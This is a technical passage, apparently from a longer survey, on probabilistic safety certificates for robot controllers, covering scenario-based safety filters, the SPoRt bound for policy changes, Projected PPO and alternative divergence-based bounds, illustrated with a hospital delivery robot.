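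Do Nascimento and colleagues tested the theorem itself by raising γ to 0.9, which makes the filter less cautious, and setting ε to 0.1, which requires 59 scenarios. They ran the controller 100 times for 90 steps each. The average share of steps with a collision stayed below 10 per cent, and they suggest discarding some scenarios to bring the average closer to that limit.

They also compared their filter with an older barrier method on a system with one state variable that starts very close to the edge of the safe set. The older method bounded the probability of leaving the set in one step by 0.99, and the scenario filter, with 88 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁴, bounded it by 0.1. The comparison covers only one step, whereas the older method was designed to bound the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a run. The new filter's guarantee for longer runs is again an average.

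Some of the theorem's assumptions are difficult to meet. The constraint must be convex, but the requirement to keep two drones apart is not, so the controller uses a linear approximation around their current positions. The program must also have a solution at every step, a requirement that do Nascimento and colleagues call challenging to satisfy. And the barrier condition implies a safe next state only if the current state is safe. After a collision, h is negative, and the system can satisfy the condition for several more steps while still unsafe.

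### Planning from recorded data

Data-enabled predictive control makes plans without a model of the system. It predicts the future as a weighted combination of segments from an earlier recording, whose weights are the decision variables. The number of variables therefore depends mainly on the length of the recording. In the scenario version by Zieglmeier and colleagues, this number equals the number of recorded steps, minus the steps used to identify the current state, minus the planning horizon, plus 1.

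They tested the method on a simulated Boeing 747 and on a nonlinear system of two water tanks. The aircraft's recording has 1,000 steps, which gives 961 variables, and the tanks' recording gives 176. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, their formula requires 19,497 scenarios for the aircraft and 3,797 for the tanks, but in the main tests they used 50 and 20. Because the number of variables, d, is then far larger than the number of scenarios, N, the binomial bound gives no guarantee for these controllers, and the evidence for them comes from the simulations.

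| Test near the limits | Violations without scenarios | Violations with scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, stored errors | 82 | 0 |
| Aircraft, errors updated in flight | 97 | 11 |
| Water tanks, errors updated in operation | 397 | 40 |

Making the aircraft safer made its tracking less accurate. Its root-mean-square error rose from 0.74 to 1.08 in speed and from 0.35 to 0.80 in climb rate, because the controller kept away from targets that lay on the limits. Tracking improved in the tanks because the scenarios also corrected a systematic error in the predictions.

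Support rank could narrow the gap between the number of scenarios the theory requires and the number used in these tests. The uncertain constraints depend on the 961 weights only through the predicted outputs. The aircraft has two outputs at each of 20 steps, so the rank is at most 40. The explicit formula then requires 836 scenarios for the aircraft instead of 19,497, and 282 for the tanks, which have five predicted outputs. Both are still well above the numbers that Zieglmeier and colleagues used.

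The controller builds each scenario by drawing prediction errors at random from a stored set, which held 400 errors in the aircraft test that used stored errors. The theorem bounds the probability of a violation when the next errors come from that same set, with each step drawn independently. If real errors persist from one step to the next, or if the set contains no errors caused by wind gusts, the true risk may be higher than the bound, and using more scenarios would not fix this. The versions that update the set during operation have no guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the errors' distribution does not change.

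Zieglmeier and colleagues ensure that the program always has a solution by letting it widen the output limits at a penalty. Whenever it widens them, the certificate applies to the widened limits, not the original ones.

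## Using a different policy from the one that was sampled

A hospital with a certified but cautious robot may want it to work faster. The policy the hospital sampled and certified is the base policy, and the faster one it wants to use is the task policy. Certifying the task policy in the same way would mean running an untested policy among patients more than a thousand times. Cloete and colleagues instead bound the task policy's risk before anyone runs it. Their method, SPoRt, starts from the base policy's bound, ε_base, and limits how far the task policy may depart from the base policy at each step. These departures multiply over an episode, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

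### Why the certificate does not transfer

A certificate from sampled episodes applies to the distribution that produced them, and changing the policy changes that distribution. Suppose the base policy takes a shortcut past the lifts on one delivery in 200, and the robot touches something on half of its shortcut deliveries and on no others. Its episode violation probability is 0.25 per cent, and 10,000 test episodes would typically give a bound of about 0.6 per cent at β = 10⁻⁷. A task policy that always takes the shortcut has a violation probability of 50 per cent, although the certificate still holds for the base policy.

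If the base policy never takes the shortcut, the recorded episodes contain no information about it, so no calculation from those episodes alone can bound the risk of a policy that takes it.

The problem also arises in ordinary scenario programs. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies decisions that change the distribution of scenarios. In its example, a filter blocks malicious prompts to a language model, and attackers rewrite their prompts in response. The binomial bound then limits the new decision's violation probability only under the distribution that the old decision produced.

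Zhu and Han assume that moving the deployed decision by a distance r changes the probability of satisfying any given constraint by at most L·r. They use this to prove that repeated sampling and optimising settles on a stable decision. It also means that a violation bound of ε under the old distribution becomes ε + L·r under the new one. But the user cannot determine L from scenarios sampled under a single deployed decision, and would have to know it from elsewhere.

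Conformal prediction has the same limitation. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated on one policy's trajectories is valid only for that policy. Both this paper and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) add a margin to the threshold to cover the change to the next policy. SPoRt instead multiplies the probability of a violation by a factor.

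### Deriving the bound

A path is the complete list of states and actions in one episode. Its probability under a policy π is

P(path) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀, a₀) · … · π(a_(T−1)|s_(T−1)) · p(s_T|s_(T−1), a_(T−1)),

where μ is the distribution of starting states and p describes how the environment responds to an action. Now divide the path's probability under the task policy by its probability under the base policy. If the hospital has changed nothing but the policy, μ and p are the same in both and cancel. What remains is a product of T policy ratios:

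P_task(path) / P_base(path) = [π_task(a₀|s₀) / π_base(a₀|s₀)] · … · [π_task(a_(T−1)|s_(T−1)) / π_base(a_(T−1)|s_(T−1))].

Let α be the maximum policy ratio, which is the largest factor by which the task policy raises the probability of any action in any state. It is never below 1, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and a policy cannot lower every one of them. Each factor in the product is at most α, so no path becomes more than α^T times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all unsafe paths gives

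P_task(violation) ≤ α^T · P_base(violation) ≤ α^T · ε_base.

The bound for the task policy is therefore ε_task = ε_base α^T. An episode that ends after seven steps needs only a factor of α^7, but the bound uses α^T so that it also covers the longest episodes.

The robot's positions and accelerations are continuous, so any individual path has probability zero and the proof has to use densities. Cloete and colleagues choose a set of states for each step and follow the density of episodes that have stayed within the chosen sets so far. Each step multiplies the ratio of the two policies' densities by at most α. They then divide the unsafe episodes into mutually exclusive sequences of sets, such as "safe, safe, unsafe", and add up the probabilities.

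The hospital does not need to know how people move in its corridors, because p cancels. The only randomness in the guarantee comes from the test of the base policy, so ε_task holds with the same confidence 1 − β as ε_base. It also holds simultaneously for every task policy that stays within the limit α, so a hospital that tries 1,000 such policies does not have to divide β by 1,000, as it would if it certified each one with its own test.

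### Changed starting points and dynamics

The general theorem of Cloete and colleagues allows a separate factor for each step and covers changes in the environment. Let the subscript 1 denote the sampled system and 2 the changed one. If

μ₂(s) ≤ α₀ μ₁(s) and p₂(s′|s, a) π₂(a|s) ≤ α_t p₁(s′|s, a) π₁(a|s)

for all states and actions and for t = 1, …, T, then

ε₂ = ε₁ · α₀ · α₁ · … · α_T.

In the shortcut example, suppose the agent always chooses its route at the fifth step. The task policy raises the probability of the shortcut from 1/200 to 1, so α₅ is 200 and all other factors are 1. The theorem multiplies the sampled policy's true risk of 0.25 per cent by 200, which gives exactly the task policy's risk of 50 per cent. With a single α for all steps, the factor would be 200^T.

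A change in the starting states also multiplies the bound only once. If the share of deliveries that start in the emergency department rises from 10 to 20 per cent and no other starting point becomes more common, α₀ is 2 for any horizon. A change in the dynamics can multiply the bound at every step. If the probability that somebody walks into the robot's path rises from 0.010 to 0.011 per step and everything else stays the same, the factor is 1.1 per step, or 7.4 over 21 steps, which raises a bound of 0.9 per cent to 6.7 per cent. Over 100 steps the factor is about 13,800.

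Cloete and colleagues suggest using the theorem for robust control, where a system must remain safe under disturbances to its normal dynamics. The user must know that every possible disturbance stays within the limits. The hospital can easily check this for a change of policy because it has both policies and can compute their ratio. But it usually has no formula for the dynamics, so the limit on p₂/p₁ must come from other knowledge of the system.

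Many physical changes make the ratio unbounded. If a new wheel moves the robot exactly 9.9 centimetres per step instead of 10, the new system reaches states that the old one never did, so the ratio is infinite. If the movement has Gaussian noise and the new wheel shifts only the mean, the ratio is still unbounded, because the ratio of the two densities keeps growing in one tail. The theorem is therefore better suited to changes in how often known events occur than to changes in physical constants.

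### How little the policy may change

For ε_base = 0.009, the value in the SPoRt experiment, the bound reaches 1 when α = (1/0.009)^(1/T). The table gives the values of α at which the bound reaches 1 and two lower levels.

| Steps T | ε_task = 1.8 per cent | ε_task = 10 per cent | ε_task = 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.034 | 1.121 | 1.251 |
| 100 | 1.0070 | 1.024 | 1.048 |
| 1,000 | 1.0007 | 1.0024 | 1.0047 |

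If the base policy turns left or right with equal probability, a task policy at the limit in the last column may turn left with a probability of 0.63 in a 21-step episode, 0.52 in a 100-step episode and 0.502 in a 1,000-step episode. At 1,000 steps, even a change in the policy too small to notice makes the bound vacuous.

A safer base policy raises the limit only slightly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of ε_base divided by T. For 100 steps, dividing ε_base by ten raises the limit from 1.048 to 1.073, and doing so takes roughly ten times as many test episodes even if the policy is safe enough.

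Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, make the same criticism, that the bound grows with episode length and becomes vacuous for long horizons. Their method certifies a region of a neural network's parameters within which the policy always picks a safe action, so its guarantee does not weaken with T. But the user must be able to label every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step, and the policy must always take its most probable action. They tested the method on small grid worlds.

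Anisimov and colleagues also write that policy-ratio methods cannot give guarantees in advance and require resource-intensive evaluations of the updated policy. This is inaccurate for SPoRt, whose bound can be computed before the task policy exists and requires test episodes only from the base policy. The criticism does apply when the bound is vacuous, because the user then has to evaluate the updated policy.

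### When the bound is tight

Whether α^T exaggerates the risk depends on how many actions in an unsafe episode the task policy makes more likely. If a violation requires the same action at every step, and the base policy takes that action with probability q each time, its violation probability is q^T. A task policy that takes the action with probability αq each time has a violation probability of (αq)^T, which is exactly α^T times as high.

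For example, a robot steers left with probability 0.8 at each of 21 steps and hits a wall only if it steers left every time, so its violation probability is 0.9 per cent. With α = 1.25, the task policy may always steer left. The robot then hits the wall in every episode, so the bound of 1 is correct.

Choosing q = ε_base^(1/T) makes this construction work for every ε_base, α and T for which the bound does not exceed 1, so no tighter upper bound follows from these three numbers alone. If the horizon is long, the construction needs an action that is fairly common under the base policy. If the action is rare, say q = 0.01, the factor α^T is still exact, but the base policy's risk over 21 steps is only 10⁻⁴².

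At the other extreme, one rare action may be enough to cause a violation. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the robot has a probability of 0.0001 of reversing without looking, which always causes a collision. The base policy's violation probability is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.00995. If the task policy raises the probability of reversing by a factor of 1.25, to 0.000125, the violation probability becomes 0.0124. The formula gives 0.00995 × 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 49 million.

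The bound is so loose here because it multiplies by 1.25 at every step of an unsafe episode, even when the robot takes an ordinary action. The base policy already takes ordinary actions with probability 0.9999, so a task policy can make them at most 1.0001 times as likely. Only the one dangerous action contributes a factor near 1.25. If a collision required m rare actions in the same episode, the risk would rise by a factor of about α^m.

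The bound can be exact for a particular violation even when α is above 1, although Cloete and colleagues, in their Appendix C.1, describe it as tight only in the trivial case α = 1, where the two policies are identical. They argue that replacing the task policy's probabilities with α times the base policy's adds "artificial" probability. The scaled probabilities at each step sum to α instead of 1, so there is always an excess when α is above 1, but it inflates the bound only if it falls on unsafe paths. In the steering example, all the excess falls on steering right, which never leads to a collision, so the bound is exact at α = 1.25. Their statement is correct if the bound has to be exact for every possible set of paths at once.

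### The same product in off-policy estimation

Exponential growth also affects estimates that make no worst-case assumption. Off-policy estimation uses episodes from one policy to estimate the average reward of another. Each episode is weighted by its cumulative importance ratio, which *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) defines as the product of the policy ratios at the episode's steps. The hospital could estimate the task policy's risk this way by summing the weights of the unsafe base episodes and dividing by the total number of episodes.

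This estimate is correct on average if the base policy gives some probability to every action that the task policy may take. However, its variance can grow exponentially with the horizon, a problem that *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the "curse of horizon". A few recorded episodes may then have nearly all the weight.

The weights spread out quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose the base policy turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the task policy uses 0.6 and 0.4. The average weight is always 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) computes the average squared weight by summing π_task²/π_base over the actions, which here gives 0.36/0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 1.04 per step. The average squared weight is about 50 after 100 steps and about 10¹⁷ after 1,000. The largest possible weight, which SPoRt uses, is 1.2^T, or about 83 million at 100 steps. An estimate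 therefore remains usable at longer episode lengths than the guarantee does, but it also fails when episodes are long enough.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids the product by comparing how often the two policies visit each state on average. The hard part is then estimating these frequencies without knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

### Projecting onto the allowed policies

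To use the bound, the hospital must keep the policy ratio at or below α in every state. SPoRt does this while the robot is driving, by replacing the action distribution that the task policy proposes at each step with the closest allowed one. The robot then draws its action from this projected policy. Since SPoRt projects the policy only in the states the robot reaches, nobody has to check the whole state space in advance.

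Cloete and colleagues work out the projection for policies that draw each action component, such as forward force or turning speed, from its own Gaussian distribution. Let component i have mean m_base,i and standard deviation σ_base,i under the base policy, and m_proj,i and σ_proj,i under the projected policy. The logarithm of the policy ratio is a quadratic function of the action. It has a maximum if every σ_proj,i is smaller than σ_base,i, and substituting the action at which it occurs gives

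maximum ratio = Π (i = 1 to n) (σ_base,i / σ_proj,i) · exp[ (m_proj,i − m_base,i)² / (2(σ²_base,i − σ²_proj,i)) ].

If the projected policy had a wider spread than the base policy, or the same spread with a different mean, the ratio would be unbounded for extreme actions. So whenever the two policies differ, the projected policy must be less random than the base policy.

With one action component and the best choice of σ_proj, the formula allows the mean to shift by at most about ln α base standard deviations when α is close to 1. For α = 1.25, the mean can shift by up to 0.21 standard deviations. At the thresholds for 100 and 1,000 steps, it can shift by up to 0.047 and 0.0047. If the robot's turning speed under the base policy has a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second, these limits are about 2, 0.5 and 0.05 degrees per second. A shift of 2.5 standard deviations requires α = 100.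 With several action components, the product of their factors must not exceed α, so a large change in steering leaves less room for a change in speed.

The projection measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Leaving out constants, it minimizes

Σ (i = 1 to n) [ −2 ln σ_proj,i + σ²_proj,i / σ²_task,i + (m_proj,i − m_task,i)² / σ²_task,i ]

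while keeping the maximum ratio at or below α and each σ_proj,i below σ_base,i. This is a convex problem. In tests on randomly generated pairs of policies, a desktop computer solved it in milliseconds even with many action components, which is fast enough for many robots. If the solver fails at some step, the robot can use the base policy for that step, since its ratio is 1.

If the base policy always takes the same action in a given state, the new policy must do the same, because any other action would have an infinite ratio. A base policy with larger standard deviations permits larger shifts for the same α, but its more random actions may also cause more violations and so raise ε_base. The hospital therefore needs a base policy that is safe despite being fairly random, whereas a robot in normal service would usually have as little randomness as possible.

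### Training with Projected PPO

The projection can make any existing task policy respect the limit. But the projected policy may perform poorly if the original was trained without the projection. Cloete and colleagues therefore developed Projected PPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts a policy's parameters in small steps to make well-rewarded actions more likely. To keep each update small, it ignores any further gain once an action's probability has changed by more than a set factor.

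Before training, the user chooses the highest acceptable violation probability ε_max and computes the largest permitted ratio, α = (ε_max/ε_base)^(1/T). Training then has five steps.

1. Run the base policy and train a value function, which predicts the future reward from each state.
2. Copy the base policy's parameters to the task policy.
3. Run the projected version of the task policy and record the probabilities of its actions.
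4. Compare the rewards with the predictions to see which actions did better than expected, and make those actions more likely under the task policy.
5. Update the value function and return to step 3.

Ordinary PPO compares the new policy with its previous version, whereas projected PPO compares the new task policy with the previous projected policy, which generated the data. With the setting that Cloete and colleagues used, an update gains nothing further from raising or lowering an action's probability by more than 20 per cent relative to the projected policy. This keeps the task policy from drifting far outside the allowed set, but only the projection enforces the limit α.

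The robot runs only projected policies during training, so the bound also covers the training episodes. It holds if the parameters change in the middle of an episode, because the derivation requires only that each step respects the limit. But it applies to each episode separately, so if the hospital accepts ε_task = 0.1, the guarantee allows an average of up to 200 violations in 2,000 training episodes.

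### The reach-avoid experiment

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on the reach-avoid property, using a simulated robot that had to reach a circular goal while avoiding a circular hazard. The robot detected the goal and hazard with a laser scanner, and it controlled its forward force and turning speed. To keep the horizon short, they had it make decisions a tenth as often as the simulator's default.

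The SPoRt experiments trained the base policy with another reinforcement-learning method, soft actor-critic, using a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.25 for entering the hazard. Training also rewarded randomness in the policy's actions, to leave room for later changes. This training caused several violations, which SPoRt does not cover because it assumes a safe base policy already exists. The paper suggests using a simulator or a safety harness for this stage.

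The time limit was T = 100 during this training, but by the end the robot needed only about 14 steps on average, so the limit was then cut to 21. The bound ε_base = 0.009, at β = 10⁻⁷, is for this shorter limit. With the original limit, the bound would have become vacuous before α reached 1.07, even if all 10,000 episodes had run without a violation.

They explain in their appendix how they chose a limit of 21 steps. A shorter limit reduces α^T but raises ε_base. For each T, they computed the largest α that keeps ε_task at a chosen level, then picked the T that allowed the most change. They set the level to 1, where the bound becomes vacuous, and got T = 21 with α = 1.246. A user who needs a bound of 10 per cent would probably choose a somewhat longer limit, because a low ε_base matters more at a stricter level.

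Cloete and colleagues compared two kinds of task policy for reaching the goal as quickly as possible. The pre-trained policy had learned without regard to the hazard and drove straight at the goal. The others were trained with Projected PPO, in a separate run for each value of α. The researchers tested the projected version of each policy in 1,000 episodes per setting and used the violations to compute a second bound with the formula for a fixed policy.

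| α | ε_base α^T | Bound from 1,000 test episodes, pre-trained | Bound from 1,000 test episodes, Projected PPO | Mean steps to goal, pre-trained | Mean steps to goal, Projected PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 per cent | about 2.5 per cent | about 2.5 per cent | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | about 10 per cent | about 2.5 per cent | about 2.5 per cent | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 100 | vacuous | much higher | about 2.5 per cent | 11.3 | 12.0 |

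At α = 1.12, successful episodes were 2.1 per cent shorter than with the base policy. This would save the hospital about a third of a step per delivery, but the guarantee would be eleven times weaker. Cloete and colleagues call the improvement measurable and the bound of 10 per cent fairly sensible, if high, but for most uses the shorter episodes would not justify the weaker guarantee.

Larger gains appeared only where the bound was meaningless. At α = 100, episodes became 14.3 per cent shorter with Projected PPO and 19.3 per cent shorter with the pre-trained policy. The pre-trained policy's average path crossed the hazard. Projected PPO kept the average path outside it and gained speed partly by making the robot's actions less random, so a high α need not mean a dangerous policy. But this result comes from a single simple environment, and the theorem does not guarantee it in others.

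The bounds of 0.9 and 2.5 per cent are not directly comparable, because the first comes from about 10,000 episodes and the second from 1,000. At α = 1 the projected policy is the base policy, so the gap between the bounds is not evidence of a change in risk. If Cloete and colleagues used β = 10⁻⁷ again, a bound of 2.5 per cent corresponds to three or four violations in 1,000 episodes, which is close to the rate behind ε_base, about 45 in 10,000. At that β, even 1,000 episodes without a violation would have given a bound of 1.6 per cent.

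For the same reason, SPoRt's bound, ε_base α^T, is lower than the one from the test episodes up to an α of about 1.05, even though those episodes came from the policy being bounded. Above that value, the comparison shows how much SPoRt's bound overstates the risk. At α = 1.25 the bound is 100 per cent, while the test episodes limit the true risk to about 2.5 per cent, so the bound is at least 40 times too high in this environment. The test is less informative about whether the risk rose at all between α = 1 and 1.25, since an increase from four to six violations in 1,000 episodes could easily be chance.

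## Keeping the guarantee useful when the policy changes

Suppose the hospital has ε_base = 0.009 and tolerates an episode violation probability of 0.1 for the task policy. The change of policy may then multiply the bound by at most 0.1/0.009, or about 11.1. The formula ε_base α^T multiplies the bound by the full ratio α at every step, even where the robot does what the base policy would have done. The hospital can allow a larger change of policy within the same factor of 11.1 by having the robot make fewer decisions, limiting the change per episode instead of per step, or measuring the change differently. It can also hand control to a fallback policy or collect new episodes.

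### Fewer decisions

The largest permitted ratio is α = (0.1/0.009)^(1/T), which is 1.12 for T = 21 and 1.024 for T = 100. T is the number of decisions, so the policy can change more at each decision if the robot decides less often. In a 100-second delivery, deciding every second gives T = 100, while deciding every five seconds gives T = 20 and α = 1.13.

Each action also lasts longer, which adds to the gain. If the turning speed again has a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second under the base policy, the task policy may shift the mean by 0.24 degrees per second at T = 100 and by 1.17 at T = 20. Over the whole delivery, these shifts add up to about 24 and 117 degrees of heading. But the base policy's random turns also last five times as long, which raises the standard deviation of their sum from 100 to 224 degrees, so the slower robot wanders more and may well touch more. The hospital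 has to certify the slow base policy from scratch.

Slow control also rules out quick reactions. At one metre per second, the robot travels five metres between decisions. A fixed emergency brake that checks the distance sensor many times a second can react between decisions. If both policies use the same brake, it counts as part of the environment and cancels from the path ratio. The sensors must also keep recording contacts between decisions, or those contacts will go uncounted.

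Cutting a delivery into shorter episodes is less straightforward. With five legs of 20 steps, a bound of 0.1 per leg would allow up to 0.5 for the delivery. The hospital can instead require the base bounds of the five legs to sum to 0.009, but this gives a total of α^20 · 0.009 only if every leg starts from the same distribution under both policies. Otherwise, the task policy's first leg changes the distribution of states in which the second leg starts by a factor of up to α^20, and by the end of the fifth leg the total factor can reach α^100 again. The robot could meet the condition by stopping on a marked spot after each leg and waiting until nothing around it depends on how it arrived, but those stops may take more time than the task policy saves. Certifying 0.0018 for each leg also takes about 8,600 clean deliveries at a total β of 10⁻⁶, compared with about 1,500 for a single bound of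 0.009.

### A budget for the whole path

The proof of the α^T bound needs a limit only on the product of the ratios along a path. If this product never exceeds B, no path becomes more than B times as likely, and

ε_task ≤ B · ε_base.

The horizon no longer appears in the bound. For a risk of 0.1, B is 11.1, and the robot can depart from the base policy at any step as long as the product of the ratios does not exceed B. A ratio of 1.25 at no more than 10 of 100 steps gives a product of at most 9.3 and a bound of 0.084. The robot can also use all of B on a single decision, making certain an action that the base policy takes 9 per cent of the time.

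The general theorem of Cloete and colleagues allows a different factor at each step, but the user has to fix those factors in advance. Tracking the ratios during the episode is more flexible. Let W be the product of the ratios for the actions taken so far. At the next step, the task policy may use any ratio up to B/W. Whenever the robot takes an action that is less likely under the task policy than under the base policy, W falls and the limit B/W rises. Once W reaches B, the robot has to follow the base policy until the end of the episode.

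Steps with a ratio below 1 reduce W, so an episode can run much longer before W reaches its limit. Take again the base policy that turns left or right with equal probability, and the task policy that turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. If every step multiplied W by the maximum ratio of 1.2, W would stay within its limit for 13 steps. But only left turns multiply W by 1.2, while right turns multiply it by 0.8. After 100 steps, the logarithm of W averages 2.0, against a limit of 2.4. It varies a lot between episodes, though, and roughly half of them reach the limit before step 100.

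This makes the policy more complicated, because the robot must keep track of W and training has to include W in the state. Otherwise the robot may use up its budget in an empty corridor and have none left at the junction where a different choice would save a minute.

### Other measures of the change

The maximum ratio measures a change of policy by the action it affects most. Other measures use the whole distribution of actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) credits work by Kakade and Langford (2002) with the idea that a new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty for the distance between the two policies.

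The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let it be at most η between the two policies' actions in every state. Now imagine two robots, one for each policy, that start in the same state and have the same luck wherever possible. While they have acted identically, they are in the same state, and they can choose the same action again with probability at least 1 − η. The probability that they ever part is therefore at most Tη, and only then can one episode be safe and the other unsafe. So

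ε_task ≤ ε_base + Tη.

For a total of 0.1, η may be 0.0043 at 21 steps and 0.00091 at 100.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the task policy from the base policy is the average logarithm of the policy ratio, taken over the task policy's actions. Logarithms turn the product along a path into a sum, so if the divergence is at most D in every state, it is at most TD between the two distributions of paths. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence, which gives

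ε_task ≤ ε_base + √(TD/2).

This penalty grows only as the square root of T. But it ignores the fact that violations are rare under the base policy. Sorting all paths into two groups, safe and unsafe, cannot increase the divergence between the distributions. Therefore ε_task is at most the largest q for which

q ln(q/ε_base) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε_base)) ≤ TD.

At q = 0.1 the left side is 0.154, so this version permits a divergence nine times as large as Pinsker's inequality does.

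The Rényi divergence is based on the average of a power λ > 1 of the policy ratio. Let M be the largest value, over all states, of the average of (π_task/π_base)^λ under the base policy. Hölder's inequality then gives

ε_task ≤ ε_base^(1 − 1/λ) · M^(T/λ).

As λ grows, M^(1/λ) approaches α and the formula becomes ε_base α^T. A smaller λ gives less weight to extreme actions that rarely occur.

The table shows how far the task policy can shift the mean of one Gaussian action component at every step, in base standard deviations, if ε_task is to stay at 0.1. The policy's spread stays the same in every row except the one for the maximum ratio, where it must also shrink.

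| Measure | T = 21 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio α | 0.11 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| Total variation | 0.011 | 0.0023 | 0.00023 |
| Kullback–Leibler, with Pinsker's inequality | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.0058 |
| Kullback–Leibler, sharper version | 0.12 | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| Rényi, λ = 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.029 |

At 100 steps, the Rényi bound permits almost four times the shift that the maximum ratio does, and at 1,000 steps twelve times. It leaves little room for improvement, because with a shift of 0.108 standard deviations at each of 100 steps, there is an unsafe event whose probability rises from 0.009 to exactly 0.1. No bound that uses only the shift, T and ε_base can therefore permit a larger shift. The Rényi bound permits 0.092 standard deviations at 100 steps, which for the robot's turning speed is still less than one degree per second.

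The comparison changes if the hospital knows only the maximum ratio. As Prinster and colleagues note, a limit on the ratio also limits the Kullback–Leibler and related divergences, but the conversion loses information. Write R for α^T. The total variation distance between the two distributions of paths can then be as large as 1 − 1/R, and the additive bound becomes ε_base + 1 − 1/R. It exceeds the multiplicative bound by

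(R − 1)(1/R − ε_base),

which is positive whenever R is above 1 and R · ε_base is below 1. So the multiplicative bound is the tighter one wherever it is informative. With α = 1.12 and T = 21, the two are 0.097 and 0.92. The Rényi bound becomes (R · ε_base)^(1 − 1/λ), which is also larger than R · ε_base, and the sharper Kullback–Leibler bound does no better.

If the robot can compute both policies' action distributions, the hospital has much more information than α alone, so it can calculate several bounds and use the smallest. The bounds all follow from the same certificate for the base policy, so choosing the smallest does not lower the confidence.

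Each limit must hold in every state the robot reaches, and the robot can enforce this while driving, as SPoRt does for α. The one exception is if the hospital measures the divergence in the other direction, from the base policy to the task policy. It then needs only the average over the states that the base policy visits, which it can estimate from recorded episodes. In that case, the permitted total over an episode is 0.074 minus an allowance for estimation error, instead of 0.154.

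### Calibrating the limit on recorded episodes

The bounds so far are worst-case bounds, which hold no matter which actions are dangerous. The recorded base episodes contain evidence about which ones are, and Prinster and colleagues use it to choose how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They cap the new policy's probability of each action at c times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

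After rescaling, the ratio can exceed the cap. If the base policy turns left or right with equal probability and the task policy turns left with probability 0.9, a cap of 1.2 lowers the probability of left to 0.6 and leaves right at 0.1. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.86 for left and 0.14 for right, so the ratio for left is 1.71. A hospital that used 1.2 as α in the formula for ε_task would understate its bound.

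To choose the cap c, the method starts with the smallest value, which reproduces the safe policy, and moves upwards. For each cap, it averages the recorded losses, weighting each by how much more likely the capped policy makes it. The average also includes the next, unseen case, treated as a violation with the largest possible weight. The method selects the largest cap such that the average stays within the tolerated risk at that cap and every smaller one.

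Prinster and colleagues study single decisions, such as which molecule to propose. If the hospital treated an episode as one decision, the episode's weight would be the product of T policy ratios. Without a path budget, that weight can reach 83 million after 100 steps in the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The unseen episode then accounts for nearly all of the total weight, so the method allows no change to the policy. With 10,000 recorded episodes and a budget of 11.1, the unseen episode adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the estimated risk. With a budget of 100, it adds about 1 percentage point, so the hospital could use a budget above 11.1 if the data show that the task policy does not favour the unsafe episodes.

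The guarantee is weaker than SPoRt's in that it limits only the average risk over the draw of the recorded data, without a separate confidence parameter. The bound also includes a term that depends on how much the chosen cap changes when one recorded case is replaced. If the average relative change is at most 2 per cent, a tolerated risk of 0.1 becomes 0.118. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these require too much computation over several rounds of updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

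They sample from the capped policy by proposing actions and rejecting some. A robot can reject a proposed turn but not an episode it has already driven, so it would need the running account of W instead. In their test on designing sequences, more than 80 per cent of the proposals soon became infeasible without the method. The method kept the infeasible share under control, and tolerances above 0.6 even slightly improved the best result. No hospital would accept a tolerance that high, and none of their experiments involves a robot acting over many steps.

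### Ratios of state frequencies

Many different paths lead to the same state, and a policy that makes some of them more likely makes others less likely. A bound based on how often the robot visits each state can take advantage of this. Let N(s, a) be the average number of times per episode that the robot takes action a in state s, up to the first contact. The probability that a contact follows directly depends only on s and a, so it is the same for both policies. Summing over all states and actions gives the episode violation probability, and therefore

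ε_task ≤ C · ε_base, where C is the largest value of N_task(s, a)/N_base(s, a).

Again, C can be as large as 11.1 for a risk of 0.1, and the formula contains no power of T. Suppose each turn puts the robot in the left or right half of the corridor, wherever it was before. Under the task policy, which turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, the robot is in the left half 1.2 times as often as under the base policy. Once there, it is also 1.2 times as likely to turn left. C is therefore about 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and the bound is 1.3 per cent whether the episode has 20 steps or 2,000.

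Because N_task depends on the environment's unknown response, *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* estimates the ratio of state frequencies from a balance condition. In the long run, how often a policy visits a state must equal how often it makes transitions into that state. Let w(s) be the unknown ratio for state s. Among recorded transitions that end in a state s′, the average of w(s) times the policy ratio for the action taken must then equal w(s′), where s is the state in which each transition starts. Each transition contributes only one policy ratio, so the ratios are not multiplied together over the horizon.

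Even a good estimate of w does not provide an upper bound on C. The balance condition must hold in every state, but finite data can check only some averages of it. If the true ratio lies outside the family of functions the user chose to search, the estimate may be wrong without any sign of it in the data. Rare states are the worst problem, because C is a maximum. If the base policy enters a certain doorway once in 10,000 episodes and the task policy once in 100, C is at least 100 and the bound at least 0.9. One recorded visit is not enough to measure that ratio, and with no visits, the data cannot rule out an infinite one. The hospital can use these estimates to choose which task policy to test, but a certificate would need additional assumptions about how the robot and the people around it move.

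### A fallback policy that takes over

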